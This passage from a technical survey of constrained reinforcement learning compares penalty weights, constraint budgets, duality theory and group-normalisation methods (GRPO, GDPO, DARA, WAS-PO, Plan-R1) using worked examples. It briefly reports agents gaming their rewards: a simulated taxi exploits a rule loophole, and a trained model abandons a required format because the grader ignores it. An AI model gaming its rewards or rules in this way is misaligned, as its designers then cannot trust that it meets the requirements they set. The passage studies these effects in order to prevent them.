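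A violation reduces the power penalty by the same proportion as the task reward. If the task reward is 1 and the power penalty is 3, the step scores −2 without a violation, −1.5 with $\delta = 0.25$, and 0 with $\delta = 1$. In the last case, the score is the same however much power the robot uses. Violations tend to occur just when the power penalty is high, because power rises with joint torque and speed, which the robot's limits also restrict.

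The effect isn't always large enough to make a violation worthwhile. If the task reward at that step is larger than the penalty, the violation still lowers the total, and the robot also risks losing later rewards. But the robot has less incentive to save power when it is moving too violently.

The remedy was to reward low power use instead of penalising high use. The term $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a constant, is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as power rises. Every part of the reward is then zero or more, so a violation can only reduce the total. In simulation, the trained robot placed its gripper with an average error of 3.22 cm. It broke no hard limits and spent up to ten times less time breaking soft limits than a robot trained without constraints. These figures are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the change to positive rewards contributed.

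### Strict priority

Strict priority keeps violations and task reward separate. The agent described by Alcaraz learns two value functions. For each action $a$ in state $s$, $Q_R(s,a)$ estimates the future task reward and $Q_V(s,a)$ estimates the future number of violations. (The thesis counts violations as negative numbers, and the sign is reversed here.) The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest expected reward:

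$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in M(s)} Q_R(s,a), \qquad M(s) = \arg\min_a Q_V(s,a).$$

The taxi example, in which the speed limit is 50 km/h, has four actions:

| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The first step removes stopping and speeding, and the second selects 50 km/h. Raising the reward for stopping to a million wouldn't change the result. If every action leads to a violation, the agent chooses the one with the fewest expected violations.

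In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, the taxi learned to earn 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking any rules. In a second version, where waiting before the pickup didn't reduce the reward, it learned to wait until evening, when the rules allowed a taxi with a passenger to exceed the speed limit. It earned the maximum reward and technically broke no rule. Strict priority can't prevent this, because the loophole was in the rules.

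The main drawback of strict priority is that the smallest difference in expected violations outweighs any difference in reward. The value functions are only estimates, so an error in the third decimal place can eliminate the best action. Alcaraz therefore tested a tolerance. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, and another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. With a tolerance of 0.3, both pass the first step, and the second action wins on reward. With a tolerance of 1, policy B would beat policy C. In one grid, the same tolerance led the taxi to take a shortcut across the pavement, committing one violation. The tolerance applies separately to each decision, so the extra violations it allows can add up over a drive.

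Alcaraz's agent uses Q-learning, which chooses among a few possible actions by comparing their estimated values. Policy-gradient methods have no such comparison step, so they have to incorporate strict priority into training in another way.

### A constraint with a budget

With a budget of one violation per drive, the constrained problem is to maximise the expected task reward $J(\pi)$ while keeping the expected number of violations, $J_c(\pi)$, at or below 1. Of the three single policies, B solves this problem. The designer chooses a number with a clear meaning, such as violations per drive, instead of an exchange rate between violations and reward.

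Choosing at random does better. If the car uses A on a third of its drives and C on the rest, it earns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 5 = 6.67$$

on average, with $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 = 1$ violation per drive. The mix meets the budget and earns more than B, but a third of the drives contain three violations. For a limit on average energy use, that may be perfectly acceptable. If the rule is supposed to hold on every drive, B is the right answer and the constraint should not be on the average.

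### What zero duality gap means

Algorithms usually solve a constrained problem by turning it back into a penalty. For a weight $\lambda$, define

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi \left[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - 1)\right].$$

This number is never lower than the best reward within the budget, since a policy that meets the budget loses nothing from the second term. Each weight therefore gives an upper bound on that reward. The *dual problem* is to find the weight that gives the lowest bound, and the *duality gap* is the difference between this lowest bound and the best reward within the budget.

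For A, B and C, the expression in brackets equals $10 - 2\lambda$, 6 and $5 + \lambda$. Their maximum is lowest at $\lambda = 5/3$, where it is 6.67. With a single policy, the car can earn at most 6 within the budget, which leaves a gap of 0.67. Mixing A and C lets it earn 6.67, which closes the gap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero in general when policies can choose actions at random. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every constraint by some margin, as C does here.

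Their proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward and expected violation are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any mixture of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy with those frequencies, and its expected reward and violation are the same mixture of the two policies' values. The curve of best reward against budget is therefore concave, so the lowest upper bound equals the best reward achievable within the budget.

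The theorem means that constraints and penalty weights describe the same set of best trade-offs. It also makes the weights easier to find in principle. The original problem is a search over all policies, and local improvements may not lead to the best one. The dual problem has only one unknown per rule, and $d(\lambda)$ is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Practice falls short of the theorem, partly because evaluating $d(\lambda)$ requires the best policy for that weight, and a policy gradient may only find a good one. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero.

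Neural networks add another error. If a network can imitate any policy to within $\varepsilon$, the loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks can't imitate every policy this closely, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of the action. Such a network can't represent a policy that brakes hard a third of the time and otherwise keeps its speed.

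Even with perfect optimisation, training with the right weight may not produce the right policy. At $\lambda = 5/3$, A, C and every mix of the two have the same mixed reward, 5, so training could return A, which has three times the permitted violations.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the tie is even worse. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at its base. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

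No choice of fixed weights trains the robot to do this. If both regions have weights below 1, the best policy returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, the reward is the same everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the reward doesn't favor the coin-tossing policy over any other.

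Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has a best policy without randomness, while a constrained problem often requires randomness. To solve this, they keep adjusting the weights while the robot operates and give them to the policy as input, so the robot switches regions when it falls behind on one.

The guarantee of a zero gap also lapses for a detector that stops sampling its answers once training is over.

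### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints rather than fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. They begin with a problem that has a single unknown, $x$, between 0 and $\pi/2$:

$$\min_x \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\cos x$ is the task loss and $\sin x$ is the quantity that the rule limits. As $x$ increases, the loss falls from 1 to 0 while the limited quantity rises from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, the lowest allowed loss is 0.87, at $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ reaches the limit.

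The penalised version minimises $\cos x + c\sin x$ for a fixed weight $c$. The graph of this function is a hump, so its lowest point is at one end. A weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which violates the limit, while a weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is well within the limit but has the highest possible loss. At exactly 1, the two ends tie. Even the theoretically correct Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58, gives $x = \pi/2$. The constrained solution is unreachable for the same reason as policy B.

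The example requires a single value of $x$, so it doesn't contradict the zero-gap theorem. Choosing each end half the time would give an average loss of 0.5 and meet the limit on average. The example therefore applies to a system that must use one fixed behaviour, and less directly to a policy that can randomise.

It also depends on penalising all of $\sin x$, including the amount the rule allows. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the excess over the limit. Minimising $\cos x + c\max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$ gives the right answer for any weight $c$ above about 1.73. Many violation scores, including the clearance score, already have this form.

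The same change lets training select policy B. If the penalty applies only to violations after the first one in each drive, and each policy commits the same number of violations in every drive, the totals are $10 - 2\lambda$, 6 and 5, so B has the highest total for any weight above 2. The training program then has to count violations over the whole drive, and the limit applies to each drive instead of to the average across drives.

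Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a suitable penalty weight is hard to find. In one experiment, they wanted a neural network with half of its parameters set to zero, and getting within one percentage point of that target took seven complete training runs with different weights. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, and reached 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment shows only that tuning is difficult.

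Their last argument is that limits improve accountability. Lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, even if the model breaks the rule more often as a result, while raising a limit from one violation per thousand drives to two is a visible change that other people can question. Testers can also check the finished system against a stated limit.

There is still a good case for fixed penalties, and Ramirez and colleagues present much of it themselves. A fixed penalty works with standard training programs, adds no new variables, and often needs only a little tuning to give an acceptable result. It also suits preferences that have no natural threshold, such as smooth steering, where a hard limit would divide acceptable from unacceptable driving arbitrarily.

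Fixed penalties can also make training more stable, because the reward function doesn't change while the policy is learning. If the penalty weight is adjusted during training, the policy and the weight can keep reacting to each other's changes, and training may oscillate or diverge. In the cosine example, the simplest method for adjusting the weight never settles, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp its updates to reach the solution. They see this as a reason to improve constrained methods. Until those methods are as dependable as ordinary training, a fixed penalty on the excess over a stated limit is a reasonable alternative, as long as someone checks the finished system against that limit.

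## How the policy gradient uses the mixed reward

With a fixed penalty weight, the plain policy gradient treats the mixed reward in a simple way. The return of an attempt is $R_{\text{task}} - \lambda R_v$, where $R_{\text{task}}$ and $R_v$ are the discounted sums of its task rewards and violation scores. Putting this return into the policy-gradient formula and splitting the average in two gives

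$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mixed}} = \nabla_\theta J_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, \nabla_\theta J_c,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total violation. The gradient of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. If raising one parameter slightly would raise the average task reward at a rate of 3 and average violations at a rate of 2, the update pushes that parameter by $3 - 2\lambda$. It goes up if $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and down if $\lambda$ is above.

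Subtracting a baseline preserves this property, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Dividing by a standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't preserve it, because the standard deviation of a sum depends on how its parts vary together and differs from group to group. Training can therefore apply a very different weight from the one the designer chose.

### Eight attempts at one task

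Suppose a language-model agent makes eight attempts at a task. Four succeed, and one of those four breaks a rule. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the violation score is 1 for the attempt that broke the rule, and the penalty weight is 1.

GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them. The three clean successes score 1, and the other five attempts score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a clean success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29. The violating success and the clean failures all have an advantage of −0.77.

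*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Here the task reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it contributes +1 to each success and −1 to each failure. The violation score has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331, so it contributes −2.65 to the attempt that broke the rule and +0.38 to each of the others.

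| Attempts | Task reward | Violation score | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean successes | 1 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| 4 clean failures | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| 1 success with a violation | 1 | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |

(These figures use the standard deviation that divides by eight. Many training programs divide by seven instead, which makes every advantage about 6% smaller.)

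Under GRPO, the agent does not learn to distinguish failing harmlessly from succeeding by breaking the rule. Normalising the rewards separately distinguishes the two and discourages the violation more strongly. GDPO then normalises again across the whole batch of groups, which changes the scale of the advantages but not their order.

The tie under GRPO occurs only because the penalty exactly cancels the task reward. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the violating success would have an advantage of +0.13, so training would make it slightly more likely. With a weight of 2, its advantage would be −1.89, compared with −0.38 for a clean failure. A designer can therefore break the tie by changing the penalty weight, without changing the algorithm.

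### The weights that training applies

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $1/\sigma$. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that adding separately normalised rewards with weights $w_k$ follows the gradient of

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k} J_k,$$

if the standard deviations are treated as constants during the update. In GDPO, each $\sigma_k$ comes from a single group, so the weights change from one group to the next.

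For a violation score of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in the group that break the rule. The effective weight therefore rises as violations become rare:

| Violations in the group | Effective penalty weight | Penalty part of a violator's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 of 8 | 3.0 | −2.6 |
| 1 of 64 | 8.1 | −7.9 |
| None | No effect | No violator |

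In a group without violations, the penalty contributes nothing, whatever its nominal weight.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO with a summed reward, by contrast, keeps the designer's relative weights in the numerator of the advantage, but the denominator depends on the variances and covariances of all the rewards. A reward measured on a large scale can dominate that denominator and determine how strongly the whole group affects the update.

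The penalty weight may be a Lagrange multiplier that training adjusts. If the rewards are summed before they are normalised, raising the multiplier also changes the denominator. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore normalises the task reward and each violation score first, then applies the multipliers.

### Groups that teach nothing

The effect of a penalty on a group depends on how much the penalty varies within it. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, write the reward of an attempt as $O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ scores how the agent got there, and $\beta$ is a weight. To find the variance, let $o$ and $\phi$ be the differences between an attempt's two scores and their group averages. The combined reward then differs from its own average by $o + \beta\phi$. Squaring this gives $o^2 + \beta^2\phi^2 + 2\beta o\phi$, and averaging over the group gives

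$$\operatorname{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2 \operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta \operatorname{Cov}(O, \Phi).$$

For a penalty, $\Phi$ is the negative of the violation score. In the eight attempts, the three terms are 0.25, 0.109 and −0.125. They add up to 0.234, whose square root is the 0.484 used above. The covariance is negative because the only attempt that broke the rule also succeeded.

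If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the outcome doesn't vary, so the first and last terms are zero and only $\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)$ remains. The agent can still learn about the rule from the group if some attempts broke it more severely than others. Otherwise, every advantage is zero.

GRPO also cancels the penalty weight $\lambda$ in a group where only the violation score varies. The numerator of the advantage is $-\lambda$ times the attempt's difference from the average violation score, and the denominator is $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the violation scores. If all eight attempts in a group succeed and one violates a rule, the violator's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty weight is 0.01 or 100. Separate normalisation keeps the weight at this stage because it multiplies by the weight after dividing by the standard deviation.

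This cancellation can be useful late in training, when the agent almost always succeeds, because even a small penalty still has its full effect. Early in training, when most groups contain only failures, it can cause the agent to learn only to follow the rules, and the easiest way to do that is often to do nothing.

### Blaming the attempt or the action

The policy gradient also needs an advantage for each action. Suppose the successful rollout that broke the rule consisted of ten actions, and only the sixth was a violation. GRPO gives all ten an advantage of −0.77, including the nine that helped complete the task. Normalising the rewards separately doesn't solve this, because all ten actions would still share an advantage of −1.65.

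Spreading the penalty can still work over many attempts. The nine useful actions also appear in successful attempts without violations, which makes the policy more likely to choose them, while the sixth action keeps appearing in penalized attempts. Spreading the penalty does add noise to the gradient, most of all when attempts are long and violations are rare.

Li and Shi attach the penalty to the offending action instead. Their rule checker uses the action and the state before it, so it can identify a destructive command or a phone call outside business hours immediately. They normalise the penalty separately and apply it only to the text of that action, while the task advantage still applies to the whole attempt. In the example, the nine harmless actions would keep their full credit for the success. On a simulated chain of file operations, merging the rule-based scores into a single return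 doubled the number of attempts needed to reach the target success rate.

Penalizing one action requires knowing which action caused the violation. This is easy for a forbidden command but harder for a collision, where the decisive mistake may have been driving too fast three seconds earlier. It is harder still for a detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 40 metres but reports them correctly at 10 metres, a penalty applied at the near miss would punish the correct report.

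Even a careful reader can struggle to find the step that caused a failure. In *My FAULT* (2026), a separate language model read failed attempts of 30 steps and picked the earliest decisive mistake in each. A blind relabelling of 48 attempts matched the model's choice to within one step in 75% of cases.

A compromise is to judge each action only by the rewards from that step onwards. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a driving planner by adding up the normalised rewards from each step to the end of the planned path. A collision then counts against all the actions before it but none of the actions after it. Leaving out the earlier rewards loses no useful information, because an action can't affect them.

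### What separate normalisation achieved

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on language models trained with two or three rewards. In the first test, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and a format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. Each group had four attempts, and the results are averages over five training runs:

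| Model and method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

They also tried keeping the summed reward but not dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model then reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. A format error lowers the reward by 1 point, while correctness can change it by 6, so without the division, a group in which only the format varies produces a comparatively small update. This probably explains much of the result.

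The second test rewarded a model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) or fewer. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO answered 29.4% correctly and exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time. With GRPO, the figures were 23.1% and 10.8%. Before training, the model had answered 29.8% correctly but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time, so GDPO made overlong answers much rarer with almost no loss of accuracy.

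Other teams' comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), Zheng, Zhai and colleagues retrained three models on the same kind of mathematics task. After 50 steps, GRPO was 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate than GDPO on all three, although it exceeded the length limit more often. In tool-calling tests by Olaleye and colleagues, GDPO earned more reward than GRPO during training with three or four rewards, but the two were level with two rewards. On new problems, GRPO did at least as well as GDPO with two and four rewards. Separate normalisation seems to help a model satisfy secondary requirements, but it doesn't reliably improve performance on the main task.

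It also doesn't make the weights easy to use. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, keeping the correctness weight at 1. On AIME problems, the share of overlong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which reward weights affected when a secondary reward took over but not the final outcome of training.

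Adding a gate, so that only correct answers received the length reward, had a larger effect. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The gate was intended to put correctness ahead of the length rule, and it did so with both methods.

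### Rewards that rarely vary

GDPO gives a rare violation a large weight within its group, but most groups may contain no violation. Zheng and colleagues measure the resulting imbalance with *advantage energy*, their term for the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch.

In the eight attempts, the task reward contributes eight advantages of +1 or −1, whose squares add up to 8. The penalty contributes one advantage of −2.65 and seven of +0.38, whose squares also add up to 8. Any reward that varies within a group of eight contributes the same amount, and a reward that doesn't vary contributes nothing. Zheng and colleagues use the standard deviation that divides by $G - 1$, where $G$ is the group size. For a batch of $B$ groups, the energy is then

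$$E = B\,q\,(G-1),$$

where $q$ is the share of groups in which the reward varies.

If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of breaking the rule, a group contains both clean and violating attempts with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

At a violation rate of 1%, the penalty varies within only 7.7% of groups of eight. The reward for a task with a 50% success rate varies within 99% of such groups, so the task reward has nearly 13 times as much energy as the penalty.

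The method of Zheng and colleagues, density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), corrects for this. Multiplying an advantage by a weight multiplies its energy by the square of that weight, so they use

$$w = \min\left(w_{\max},\ \sqrt{q_{\max}/q}\right),$$

where $q_{\max}$ is the share for the reward that varies most often. In the example, the penalty would get an extra weight of 3.6. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the formula would call for a weight of 11. In their mathematics experiments, Zheng and colleagues capped the weight at 5, because a few unusual groups could otherwise dominate training.

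DARA mainly made learning faster. In tool calling, the smaller model's format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. By the end of the tool-calling runs, DARA and GDPO were close in accuracy and format. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its answers within the length limit after 50 to 56 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model took 59 to 66 steps, compared with 111.

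The symmetric version of DARA, which amplifies positive and negative advantages alike, reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's overlong answers after 50 steps to 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for GDPO. However, its accuracy was also lower, at 56.0% compared with GDPO's 57.5%. A fixed weight of 5 on the length reward was worse than a weight that adapted to the batch. In one comparison on a smaller model, the fixed weight lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and reduced overlong answers only from 4.2% to 3.1%.

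Zheng and colleagues prefer an asymmetric version that amplifies only positive advantages, and it kept more accuracy in the mathematics tests. It seems less suitable for rare violations, because in the eight attempts it would amplify the +0.38 that each clean attempt gets for keeping the rule and leave the violating attempt's −2.65 unchanged.

Using larger groups is a simpler way to get both clean and violating attempts in the same group when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, 47% of groups would contain both if each had 64 attempts instead of eight. Zheng and colleagues varied the group size while keeping the total at 2,048 attempts per step. GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently with small groups, but reliably with groups of 16 or 32.

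### Correlated rewards

Two rewards that always rise and fall together act as one reward with their combined weight. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and a nearly identical reward has a weight of 0.5, training effectively gives accuracy a weight of about 1.5. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this double counting with a method called WAS-PO.

The method normalises each reward over the whole batch and then *whitens* the results. Whitening converts correlated signals into uncorrelated ones, each as close as possible to one of the originals. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards and $w$ is the list of chosen weights, whitening applies the weights

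$$\Sigma^{-1/2} w$$

to the normalised rewards. With uncorrelated rewards, this leaves $w$ unchanged.

The correction can reverse a reward. For two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$, the lighter one gets a negative weight when their correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, the format weight turns negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets a higher advantage than one in the right format.

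Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on school mathematics problems. The model earned the format reward only if its answer was both correct and properly formatted, which made the two rewards nearly identical. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The grading program also accepted the last number in the text, so the model could abandon the format without losing any accuracy reward.

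A driving reward could meet the same condition. A collision usually ends the trip, so completing the trip and avoiding collisions are positively correlated. If the collision penalty had the smaller weight and the correlation were high enough, whitening would favour collisions among trips with the same task reward. When violations help the agent succeed, as in the eight attempts, the correlation is negative and this reversal can't occur.

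In tool calling, WAS-PO's training reward was 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, but 1.5% lower with two. The gains didn't carry over to new problems, where WAS-PO scored about 0.49 with four rewards, compared with 0.52 for GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for improving accuracy on such problems. It's also unclear how much whitening contributed, because WAS-PO also replaces GDPO's group normalisation with batch normalisation, and they separated the two changes only in the two-reward test.

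### Rare safety failures in driving

Tang and colleagues found a different problem with GRPO while training Plan-R1, a planner that generates a car's path in half-second segments. The planner's reward is a product, so a collision or leaving the drivable area sets the reward for that step to zero. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of terms for comfort, progress, obeying the speed limit and keeping enough time before a possible collision.

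GRPO can penalize slight discomfort as heavily as a collision. In a simplified example with one score per path, one group of four has three paths that score 0.90 and a slightly uncomfortable one that scores 0.88. Another group has three paths that score 0.90 and one that ends in a collision and scores 0. In both groups, GRPO gives the worst path an advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58. Groups with only minor differences are also far more common.

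Tang and colleagues therefore subtract the group mean but divide by a fixed constant, 0.1, instead of the group's standard deviation. They call this variance-decoupled GRPO. The uncomfortable path now has an advantage of −0.15 and the collision −6.75, a ratio of 1 to 45 that matches the difference in their scores.

They tested the planner in simulated drives based on recorded traffic. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100:

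| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 94.83 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
| Followed by GRPO | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.65 |
| Followed by variance-decoupled GRPO | 97.32 | 91.94 | 91.23 |

GRPO improved the overall score but made collisions more common, even though the reward was designed to prioritize safety. The fixed constant reversed the increase in collisions, but the car made less progress than with GRPO. Tang and colleagues also report that the constant reduced the share of groups with a safety violation from 6.7% to 4.7%. The constant changes the overall strength of the updates as well as their balance, and the change in strength could explain part of the gain. But performance was stable for constants between 0.0001 and 0.1, so update strength alone is unlikely to explain it.

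### Where the methods disagree

The methods differ in how they weight a reward that varies little. DARA raises the weight of a reward that varies in few groups. DVAO, a rival method that Zheng and colleagues tested, multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation within the group, so a rare violation counts for less. Variance-decoupled GRPO keeps the original scale.

Applied to the eight attempts, with the advantage of a clean success set to 1 for comparison, they give:

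| Method | Clean failure | Success with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, DVAO or variance-decoupled GRPO | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| GDPO | −0.45 | −1.19 |
| Symmetric DARA, with 1% violations and 50% success across the batch | +0.15 | −3.60 |

GRPO, DVAO and variance-decoupled GRPO differ only in how much weight they give the group relative to other groups. Within the group, all three treat the violating success and the clean failure as equally bad. DARA separates the two outcomes most clearly, but it also gives a clean failure a positive advantage, so training makes such failures more likely.

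Another competing method, GD²PO, discards attempts whose normalised rewards have opposite signs. Here it would discard the attempt that succeeded at the task but broke the rule, along with all four that failed but obeyed it. The agent would then learn nothing directly from the only violation in the group.

The methods also differ in how they rank a success that breaks the rule against a failure that keeps it. GDPO ranks the violating success below the clean failure. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) normalises a primary and a secondary reward separately, but combines them so that the secondary one can't overturn the ranking set by the primary one. The violating success therefore ranks above every failure if task success is primary, but below clean failures if keeping the rule is primary. The designer has to choose between these rankings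 explicitly, whereas in GDPO the ranking depends partly on how many attempts in the group broke the rule.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the original scale of a reward reflects its intended importance. Plan-R1 deliberately penalises a collision far more than discomfort, and dividing by the group's standard deviation erases that information. In the tool-calling test of Liu and colleagues, the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward but was not meant to matter six times as much. Separate normalisation is more suitable there because a fixed constant would preserve the accidental difference.

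Benchmark results don't resolve this question. On the larger tool-calling model, Zheng and colleagues found that GDPO, DVAO, GD²PO and both versions of DARA finished within 0.6 percentage points of one another in accuracy and 0.8 points in format. These tests also used format and length requirements that the models often violated at the start. Of the four main studies, only Plan-R1 tested rare safety failures, and its results support keeping the original scale when the designer has deliberately set large penalties for those failures.

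## Setting and adjusting the penalty weight

Designers rarely know the right penalty weight in advance. They can look for it by putting the task reward and the penalty on comparable scales, estimating how much task reward would offset a violation, training policies with a range of weights around that estimate, and plotting each policy's task reward against its violations. They can then fix the weight or let the training algorithm adjust it.

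### Comparable scales

The penalty weight has to rise in proportion to the task reward, as in the taxi example. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, remove this dependence by multiplying the violation gradient by

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta J_{\text{task}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\theta J_c \rVert},$$

the length of the task gradient divided by the length of the violation gradient. If the lengths are 6 and 2, $\beta$ is 3, and a penalty weight of 1 makes the two gradients equally strong. They tested this on a simulated robot with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training went very differently on the three scales without the correction and almost identically with it. The drawback is that $\beta$ changes during training, so the designer no longer knows how much task reward a violation costs.

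Language-model training often combines rewards with very different ranges, such as a yes-or-no format check and an open-ended quality score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, fix the scales before reinforcement learning begins. Their starting model, which answers medical questions, first produces a large set of answers. The training program records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward $r_k$, and from then on uses

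$$\tilde r_k = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},\, -5,\, 5\right).$$

They call this *reference-frozen normalisation*. If the starting model breaks a rule in 10% of its answers, a violation score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a violation changes the normalised score by 3.3. The change is still 3.3 after the violation rate falls to 1%. If the program kept recalculating the statistics, the change would grow to 10, much as it does when each group is normalised separately.

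Freezing works less well for rules that the starting model rarely breaks. At a starting rate of 1%, the clipping meant for outliers would cut the effect of a violation from 10 to about 5. If the model never broke the rule in the first set of answers, the standard deviation would be zero and the formula would fail. Xu and colleagues normalise the rewards this way under every weighting method they compare, so their comparison doesn't show how much the normalisation helps.

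### What a violation is worth

A penalty deters a violation only if it exceeds what the agent gains from the violation, and a designer can estimate that gain before training. If running a red light saves 30 seconds and each second is worth 0.1 points, the penalty has to exceed 3 points. The penalty has to be much larger if the violation score counts only the bad outcomes of a risky action. Suppose driving too close to the car ahead also gains 3 points and leads to a collision 1% of the time. If the reward penalises only collisions, the penalty for each collision has to exceed 300 points.

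If the penalty weight is too high, the agent stops doing its task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the upper bound, defined as the largest weight up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. The bound was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 in two of the robot tasks and 30 in the other two, so a weight that suits one task can be far too high for another.

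### Sweeping the weight

A sweep trains a separate policy for each of several weights. Each weight should be a constant multiple of the previous one, such as 2 or 3 times, because the right value may be uncertain by a factor of a hundred. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran a large sweep on eight simulated tasks. In four, a simple robot had to move around hazards, and in the other four, a robot had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. They trained with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds (different random starting points) for each.

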